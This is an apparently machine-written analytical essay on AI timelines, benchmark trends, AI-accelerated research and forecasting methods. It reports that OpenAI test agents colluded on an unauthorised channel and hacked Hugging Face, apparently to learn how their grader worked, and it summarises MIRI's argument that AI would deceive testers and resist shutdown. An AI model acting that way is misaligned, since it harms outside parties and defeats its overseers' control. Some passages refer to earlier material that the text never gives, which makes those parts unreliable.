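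Hard tests of knowledge and reasoning now stay difficult for AI for little more than a year. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, and reports that the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The same model scored 99.9% when it ran with OpenAI software features designed to manage its working memory. The foundation did not claim that the model was AGI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disputed that it was.

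Scores on ordinary office work are lower. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's general capability index, one of which, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

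The most detailed criticism of the trends is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the writer Ramez Naam compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He looks at the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than 50%. On real work, that length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

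Part of the gap is expected, because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows a particular piece of software well might finish up to ten times faster. If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, performance on real work would trail the chart by about a year and a half.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the figure for real work at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, moving the chart's dates later by a fixed amount won't correct it. But the comparison covers only a few months at one company, and staff may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate.

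### Whether AI research feeds on itself

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading research at the company by mid-2027, and AI plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

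An outside check followed in November, after METR's researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own index rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

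Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, so without AI's help progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a less established source, says the rate of progress falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR includes models from every developer. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be one company catching up with its rivals, which is also Naam's interpretation of the public record.

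Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, but they could be accurate even if research overall is only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and does not affect the other 45%. The work would then take 0.55/12 + 0.45, or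 about half, of the original time. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, research would be only about 2.2 times as fast. Further gains would depend on the other 45%, which might include choosing what to study and waiting for experiments to finish.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research s times as fast, but the next doubling takes d times as much research because the easiest discoveries come first. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before.

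| s | d | Time for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 12 months, 10 months, 8.3 months ... | any number of doublings fits into six years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 12 months, 14.4 months, 17.3 months ... | progress slows down |

AI speeds up research in both rows, but the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway growth only in the top row. No real process could double forever, so "six years" means only that the model predicts explosive growth until some limit stops it.

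If AI caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, that suggests s is larger than d. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Both findings could be right, since money also buys staff, data and computing for experiments. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a study in which the largest past improvements in AI methods depended on more hardware. If that remains true, millions of automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

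Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully develops its own successors less than a year away. METR partly supports him, since it saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months. But it says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his own forecast, and doubts that anyone else knows it either. "Almost certainly by 2030" is hard to defend while s and d are this uncertain.

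### Yudkowsky and Soares on the outcome

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares defend their certainty about the outcome by distinguishing easy calls from hard calls. Adler, in a review with the same title as the book, explains the difference with an ice cube in a cup of water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Similarly, a person who plays the chess program Stockfish will lose, although nobody can say in advance which moves will beat them.

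The date of superhuman AI is a hard call. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the physicist Leo Szilard's warning about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard was right that such weapons were possible, but he could not have known that the first would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome, in contrast, is an easy call. MIRI's version of the argument runs as follows:

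1. AI will not stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game of Go to far surpassing every human player in three days, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.
2. A superhuman AI will pursue goals. To finish long and difficult tasks, a system must keep working towards a result despite obstacles, whether or not it has anything like human desires.
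3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Developers do not write a model's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Evolution favoured people who ate nutritious food, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads them to junk food.
4. The AI will take resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal.
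5. People will lose the conflict, and developers will not get a second try.

The conclusion applies only to superhuman AI built with something like present methods and understanding, and MIRI's figure of over 90% assumes that governments do not intervene. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect humanity to survive, because people might stop in time or find better methods.

Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book leaves open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what will happen before superhuman AI exists. The comparison with evolution leaves out a lot, because no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and change course. An AI that tried to seize power would face other AI systems, security measures and people who had learned from earlier incidents.

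Much depends on whether developers get only one try. If AI becomes more capable gradually, they can study systems that are almost dangerous and fix what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI too weak to kill everyone is a poor guide to one that could, just as tests on Earth are a poor guide to how a spacecraft will behave near Mars. Kraus answers that they do not explain why the two kinds of AI should differ so sharply. Their case would be much stronger if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, so it depends partly on the same unsettled question about self-improvement as the case that the danger is near.

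The ice cube comparison also makes the prediction look easier than it is. People are sure that ice melts because they have seen it melt countless times and have a well-tested theory of heat. Confidence in Stockfish likewise rests on the huge number of games it has won. Nobody has observed a generally superhuman AI, so confidence about what it would do has to come almost entirely from the argument.

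### The attack on Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 gave the argument some evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

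METR (2026) examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

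The attack shows that AI systems can take harmful actions their developers did not authorise, coordinate them on a large scale, and go unnoticed for days. It also weakens the claim that AI is safe because it has no evolved desire for power. The agents did not need such a desire to break into another company, because the break-in could help them with an ordinary task.

The attack does not show that the agents could threaten humanity. To do so, AI would have to obtain money and computing power and keep itself running despite determined efforts to shut it down. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew about them. Axios reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published before the attack, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The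 attack suggests that they have improved at the first two, but it provides little evidence about their ability to resist shutdown.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also distinguishes warning signs from catastrophe. METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

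### When evidence justifies high confidence

Ordinary evidence can be strong enough to justify an extreme probability, so holding one isn't necessarily arrogant. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, the AI safety researcher Mark Xu recalls telling a stranger his name. Before he spoke, the odds that a random person was called Mark Xu were at best one to a million. Afterwards, the stranger would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driving licence said "Mark Xu".

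Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

When someone says their name is Mark Xu, the odds that it is can move from 1:1,000,000 to 20:1. This requires the statement to be 20 million times as likely if it is true as if it is false, and it is, because people who are not called Mark Xu almost never say that they are. High confidence can therefore be reasonable after very little evidence, provided that evidence would have been very unlikely if the claim were false.

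Other people's evidence is much weaker. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, imagines asking a person whether they are evil. The answer "no" changes the odds by less than a factor of two, since evil people would also say no. In a reply to Xu, Marcello Herreshoff adds that evidence can run out before anyone reaches certainty. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, checking a stranger's licence can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the stranger's name, however carefully they look.

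Suppose a person starts with a 20% credence in AGI by 2030, which is odds of 1:4. They judge that test scores would be three times as likely to rise this fast if AGI were coming by 2030 as they would be otherwise. This raises the odds to 3:4, or about 43%. To reach 95%, they would need evidence that multiplies the original odds by 76. Four independent pieces of evidence that each triple the odds, including the test scores, would be enough, since 3⁴ is 81.

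Time horizons, test scores and capability indexes come from the same models and mostly measure tasks with answers that are easy to check, so counting them as separate evidence would greatly exaggerate their strength. Other kinds of evidence would add more, such as models meeting an employer's standard across ordinary jobs, or research continuing to accelerate while staff and computing stay fixed.

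Evidence about the outcome is even harder to get. MIRI is right that a chatbot's polite and helpful behaviour offers little reassurance, because a deceptive system would also behave well when it had reason to expect a test. But the attack on Hugging Face is not strong evidence of doom either, since careless testing could lead to break-ins whether or not people eventually learn to control AI. An experiment that reliably revealed a model's goals, and showed whether they persisted as the model became more capable, could change the odds much more in either direction.

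## The case for deep uncertainty, with or without a number

In 2009 Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson recorded a conversation about how soon machines might become far more intelligent than people. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was then an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said such machines were compatible with physics as he understood it, and that he could find no reason in principle why they would never come. Yudkowsky expected them within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable.

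Aaronson based this figure on the record of AI research. In the 1960s, researchers treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, then discovered how hard it was to compete with a billion years of evolution. Aaronson's uncertainty was "in the exponent", so he could not say whether AI would take 10³ or 10⁴ years, and it might take only hundreds.

Yudkowsky pointed out that modern science, counting from Galileo, was only about 400 years old. He asked whether people 5,000 years from now would have superconducting quantum computers the size of the moon and still be unable to get human-level intelligence out of them. Aaronson found that plausible. Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson felt building a mind was extremely hard and had picked a number of years that sounded equally impressive, rather than estimating one. Aaronson said this was basically correct.

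Aaronson's seemingly humble range, from hundreds of years to tens of thousands, leaves almost no probability for the next few decades. It amounts to a confident denial that superintelligence would arrive in the period Yudkowsky was worried about. Yet Aaronson also said that if a handful of people working in a basement could create superintelligence, he had no intuition that it couldn't happen within 20 years. He just doubted that it would happen that way. Suppose he had given the basement route a 10% chance of being the right one, and a 30% chance of success within 20 years if it was. That route alone would have given him a 3% credence in superintelligence by 2029, which is hard to reconcile with "a few thousand years".

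In 2023, people on Twitter mocked the conversation, and Aaronson agreed in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong. He partly defended his younger self, writing that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, whereas progress came from training ever larger neural networks, which neither of them foresaw. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to predict this. When he saw the evidence, he changed his mind and took a job at OpenAI working on AI safety.

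Aaronson now thinks he was wrong to put the burden of proof only on people who said that a dramatic change would happen, and not on people who said it wouldn't. He thinks most of the world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. Nobody has refuted the guess that superintelligence would take a few thousand years, because it still hasn't arrived. But Aaronson admits that he gave too low a chance to rapid change within a decade or two, and that admission would hold even if progress stopped tomorrow.

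### A distribution that includes early and late dates

Toby Ord also thinks nobody knows when AI will transform the world, but he spreads his credence over both the near and the distant future. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that equally clever and well-informed people, many from other fields, are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly.

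Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80%, 40% and 10%. Someone who can't tell which to trust should average the three, which gives about 43%. Averaging their forecasts for every year produces a broader distribution than a typical forecaster's.

Ord adds that many experts already hold broad distributions, including some whom the public associates with a single year. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then.

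| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |

The first and last columns mark the ends of an 80% interval, so each man gives a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it. Ord's row is for AI that both could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

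Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. The present term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13% and everything later 24%, so no single term is more likely than not. If Kokotajlo told a minister his median, "four years", the minister would probably take that to mean "three to five years" and miss most of what he believes.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median forecast about a year and a half earlier, partly because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. It also noted that the group's forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to slow it down would need to add some years.

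These distributions have long right-hand tails because AI Futures Project expects developers' computing power and staff, which are now growing very quickly, to grow more slowly later. If advanced AI does not arrive during the fast period, each later year brings less progress, and the remaining probability spreads over many more years. A forecaster who learns that AI is taking longer than expected can therefore become less certain of when it will arrive.

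In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters disagree about how much to trust their shared model. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's because three methods of extrapolation gave him nearly the same date.

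One weakness in Ord's argument is that nearly all the experts whose distributions he compares think AGI is possible and regularly forecast it. His average leaves out Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible. Someone who gave them a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise followed Ord, would put the chance of transformative AI by 2126 at 81% instead of 90%. This change is small and makes the distribution even broader. A more important weakness is that Ord treats the experts as roughly equal, since anyone with good reason to trust one of them over the rest would lose information by averaging.

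Someone with a broad distribution still has to reject some other forecasts. Ord gives about a one in five chance that advanced AI arrives within five years of his essay. Together with the other figures in the table, this implies that the chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, averages roughly 4% until 2031, 6.5% from then until 2038, and 2% afterwards. Someone who believes this can't also accept the Effective Altruism Forum contributor's odds of less than one in 1,000 for AGI before the end of 2032, unless the two mean very different things by advanced AI. They also can't accept Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030.

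Ord's distribution covers when transformative AI might arrive, so the danger needs a separate estimate. If transformative AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe whenever it arrived, his dates would imply a 2% chance of a catastrophe from AI built by 2031, 5% by 2038 and 9% by 2126. With the same dates but a 90% chance of catastrophe, each figure would be nine times as high.

### Planning for early arrival

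Ord compares a government that hears about this uncertainty to a mayor whose town lies next to a volcano. If experts give the volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, it probably won't erupt, but the mayor can't plan as though it certainly won't. Waiting for the uncertainty about AI to clear doesn't work either, since it may last until AI is already transforming the world.

Some people who work on AI safety accept the broad distribution but still think most of their colleagues should concentrate on the possibility that advanced AI arrives in the next few years. Few people work on the problem now, so each of them can make more difference. A world that resembles today's is also easier to prepare for. Early arrival would be more dangerous because safety methods and laws would be less developed. Preparations for an early date often remain useful if AI comes late.

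Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance of arriving later. One project would help only if AI arrives within five years, and another only if it arrives later. If both would do the same amount of good when they help, the second has four times the expected value. If the first would do five times as much good, it has the higher expected value, because 0.2 × 5 = 1 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

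The chance of early arrival is 20% in both calculations. Only the usefulness of the work differs, so this reply to Ord is about what to do rather than what to believe. A family can insure its house against fire without expecting it to burn down. But preparing for an early date is easy to confuse with expecting one, because a person who spends every working day preparing for AI in 2028 may start to talk, and then to think, as though 2028 were the likely date.

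Ord agrees that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that AI safety specialists already lean far enough that way. By his figures, a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding a research field or training students can also pay off enormously if there is time. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, question whether work aimed at early arrival does more good. People who agreed on that question could still disagree about when AI will arrive.

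### Three ways to justify a probability

Ord is uncertain about the date but puts numbers on his uncertainty. Others think it is a mistake to give numbers at all, especially for extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

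A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar cases, as an insurer does when it prices a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

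A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, can infer from them how often large ones happen, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests around the world. No comparable theory connects AI progress with human extinction.

The remaining way to estimate the risk is judgement, and people's estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the same kind of speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer.

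A good record on other questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare events, so it cannot show whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it honestly, and the other never reports less than 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the honest one is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore overstate every tiny risk ten thousandfold without anybody noticing.

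This is a strong argument against treating "3%" as a measurement. It is a weaker argument for any particular view of the risk, since a record that can't distinguish 1% from one in a million doesn't favor either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the tendency of worried people to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might understate it, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify doing so.

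That resembles the one-sided burden of proof that Aaronson came to regret, but it has a different basis. Aaronson was forming a belief, and someone forming a belief has no reason to favour the status quo. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about what a democratic government may do to its citizens, and they do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity. One can consistently hold that the risk may well be 5% and that nobody has justified the figure well enough to base a law on it.

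Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the danger of two futures, so it needs the kind of support that they say nobody has. A reader, Englander, made this point in a comment, asking whether the same uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that fit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. Englander's objection suggests that the policies should also do good if the risk is high, and far fewer policies would meet both conditions. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, rejects the general thesis in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* and maintains that probabilities for unique events can be useful to policymakers.

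### Aaronson's limits on Bayesian reasoning

In the 2009 conversation, Aaronson objected more generally to applying probabilistic reasoning to everything. He was willing to use it in limited areas, where he understood the possibilities and what it meant to have a credence in each before seeing any evidence. When Yudkowsky asked for a date, Aaronson gave one "as a game".

Nobody can list all the possible futures of AI and divide the probability among them, as one can with the six outcomes of a die roll. A complete list in 2009 would have included chatbots trained on most of the text on the internet, which hardly anyone had thought of. If the probabilities on an incomplete list add up to 100%, at least one of them is too high. A forecaster can add an entry for "something else", but can only guess its probability from how often such lists have left out something important.

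In a 2023 interview with Filan, Aaronson said he would instead look a short way ahead, at solvable problems where people can use a mathematical theory or experiments to find out when they are wrong. He said science has advanced this way. For years the study of AI risk had neither, so he kept his distance until language models gave researchers something to experiment on.

This is good advice about choosing research, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to vote before the research is finished. Aaronson doesn't strictly follow his own rule. He told Filan that he occasionally accepts bets if he feels strongly enough, and he has given a figure of about 2% for one kind of AI catastrophe. In 2023 he wondered whether he should stop making predictions, because people kept talking him into predictions he later regretted.

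### A range in place of a point

Some philosophers propose a compromise between giving a single probability and giving none. They say that when evidence is thin, a person's credence should be imprecise, meaning a set of probabilities, often a range such as 1% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor touch on this idea when they remark that a forecaster's true belief about AI tends to be a wide range, while scoring rules assume a single value.

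An imprecise credence differs from a broad timeline. Ord's distribution covers a century but is precise, because it gives exactly 50% to arrival by 2038. Someone with an imprecise credence might give the same claim a range of 20% to 80% and refuse to choose a figure within it.

Ranges are attractive because they show how much evidence lies behind a credence. Someone who must give a single number would say 50% for heads on both a well-tested fair coin and a trick coin of unknown bias. With ranges, they might say 48% to 52% for the first coin and 10% to 90% for the second.

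Someone who holds a range of probabilities learns from evidence by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in the range. Suppose their credence that AI will threaten humanity runs from 0.1% to 50%, and they see evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The lower end rises to 1% and the upper end to 91%, so the range widens. Evidence a thousand times as likely would have moved it to between 50% and 99.9%. Someone who starts with every probability between 0 and 1 could never learn anything this way, because the range would still cover all of them after any such evidence.

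The person must therefore rule out some probabilities at the start and then defend the ends of the range. If nobody can justify 3%, it isn't obvious how anyone could justify 0.1% and 50% as the ends. Defenders of ranges can answer that the ends need less precision than a single number does, since a rough range claims less. That seems right, but it makes imprecise credences a more honest way to report ignorance without reducing it.

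### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen draws an optimistic conclusion from uncertainty about AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Nobody can foresee the effects of AI, he writes, just as nobody had much idea at the start what printing or fossil fuels would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything works together. He concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

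Scott Alexander names this fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. It concludes that "it will be fine" because "we have no idea what will happen". He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander tries three ways to improve Cowen's argument. The first is that inventions almost never kill everyone, so the starting probability should be very low. But one could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and get a starting probability near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of 100 possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. But nothing makes the outcomes equally likely, and a person could lower the estimated risk from the starship just by thinking up more harmless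 reasons for its visit. The third is that a danger nobody has proved counts as zero. Alexander recalls that doctors reasoned this way in early 2020 about whether the new coronavirus could spread between people.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is open to a similar objection. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and must argue for any other figure. The rule therefore gives 50% each to "AI threatens humanity" and "AI doesn't". But if the threat is split into extinction and permanent loss of control, and those two and "neither" are treated as equally likely, the chance of a threat becomes two in three. Someone who knows nothing has no reason to prefer either division. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule for his own estimate, then 33%, which he says he reached after a lot of thought.

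Cowen also makes an argument that Alexander doesn't address in his reply. He believes the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so there is no safe and familiar world to preserve. In his view, people have to choose between an unpredictable future with AI's benefits and another unpredictable one without them, and AI might help with other threats to human survival. This argument doesn't treat uncertainty as safety, but it supports going ahead only if the benefits are worth any extra danger. Someone who really had no idea how dangerous AI was could not judge whether they are.

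Ord applies the same standard to dates. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common mistake. According to Wiblin, the interviewer, Ord still had a median of 2038 but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### Whether a choice reveals the odds

Someone might accept all of this and still decline to name a probability because they think they can act sensibly without one. This is sometimes true. If a safety measure costs little and would be useful whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in three, nobody needs to know the probability to decide to adopt it. Better security at AI companies may be such a measure, since it also prevents ordinary theft.

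Trouble starts when the right choice depends on the risk. Let a measure cost c, and let it prevent a loss L if AI would otherwise threaten humanity. Judged by expected cost alone, it is worthwhile when the probability p of the threat satisfies

p > c / L

If a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 1%. This threshold doesn't settle the choice for a person whose credence runs from 0.1% to 10%, because it lies inside that range. They must still either adopt the measure or not, and postponing the decision means not adopting it for now. If they reject it, they act like someone who puts the risk below 1%.

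One choice shows only which side of a threshold a person is on, not an exact probability. Several choices can reveal more, but they can also conflict. Suppose someone pays 1 for a measure that would prevent a loss of 50, which makes sense only if the risk is above 2%. They then refuse to pay 1 for a measure that would prevent a loss of 200, which makes sense only if the risk is below 0.5%. No probability fits both decisions, and the person has turned down four times as much protection for the same price.

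Deciding cautiously with a range of probabilities can also mean missing a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone is offered two bets, one at a time, on whether AGI will arrive by 2035. The first wins $15 if it does and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it doesn't and loses $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose credence ranges from 20% to 80%, and who accepts a bet only if it looks good at every point in that range, will refuse both. Anyone with a single number will take at least one, because the first is favourable above 40% and the second below 60%. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, which works as long as they know the second is coming.

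The threshold formula also assumes that only expected costs matter. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that assumption for government, because they think a state needs reasons its citizens can accept before it limits their freedom. If a minister refuses to restrict AI on those grounds, the refusal doesn't show that the minister thinks the risk is low. But unless the minister would refuse however great the danger, some level of risk would justify a restriction, and citizens can fairly ask roughly what that level is and why the minister thinks the present risk is below it.

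## How to spread probability over very long periods

Anyone who gives a probability that AI will threaten humanity also has to divide it among possible dates. Someone has to build the AI, and nearly all the years before the heat death of the universe come after the last stars have burned out, so those years shouldn't all be treated as equally likely. Equal likelihood would give the next century a share of about 10⁻⁹⁸, and a person could then dismiss the danger without learning anything about AI.

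Better methods start from some evidence. The most basic evidence is that researchers founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 and have not produced AGI in about 70 years of work. The methods below ignore almost everything else, including how capable AI has become, so none of them can settle when AGI will arrive. They can help show how much of a forecast comes from the evidence and how much from the forecaster's assumptions.

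### A constant yearly chance

The simplest model gives AGI the same hazard rate h every year. Then

P(no AGI after T years) = e^(−hT)

If AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving each year until it does, the chance that it arrives within a million years is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Within ten million years, the chance is about 99.995%.

The formula also works for threats, if h is the yearly chance of an AGI that threatens humanity. To keep the total chance of a threat below 1% over 10¹⁰⁰ years, h would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰². That is about as unlikely as winning a one-in-ten-million lottery almost 15 times in a row. Nobody could justify so small a number from evidence about AI, unless the evidence showed that h is exactly zero.

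The yearly risk does not have to be nearly as low if humanity will not last that long. If humanity lasts another million years, a risk of one in 100 million a year keeps the total at 1%. Putting the risk that low is still a bold claim about a technology that some of the world's richest companies are trying to build.

### Learning from 70 years of failure

Nobody knows h, but the failures so far say something about it. The formula that gave 92% for the trick coin is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out. To apply it here, treat each year of research as a trial and start, as with the coin, by taking every chance of success to be equally likely. After 70 failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. For the next ten years,

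P(no AGI) = 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

This leaves a 12.3% chance that AGI arrives within ten years. The yearly chance falls for as long as AGI doesn't arrive, and would be 1/142 after another 70 years without it. In this model, the chance falls because each year without AGI is evidence that it was hard to build all along, not because it becomes harder.

Laplace's rule clearly overestimates the chance of early success, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, although very ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. These figures treat each year as one trial, and they change with the length of the trial. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

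*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for the effect of trial length. For AGI, that effect is now small, because 70 years of failures outweigh the starting assumption. Counting days instead of years raises the chance of AGI in the next ten years only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

Another problem, raised in the online discussion of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that the rule assumes the same chance of success in every trial, but better technology should make AGI easier to build over time.

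### Gott's rule

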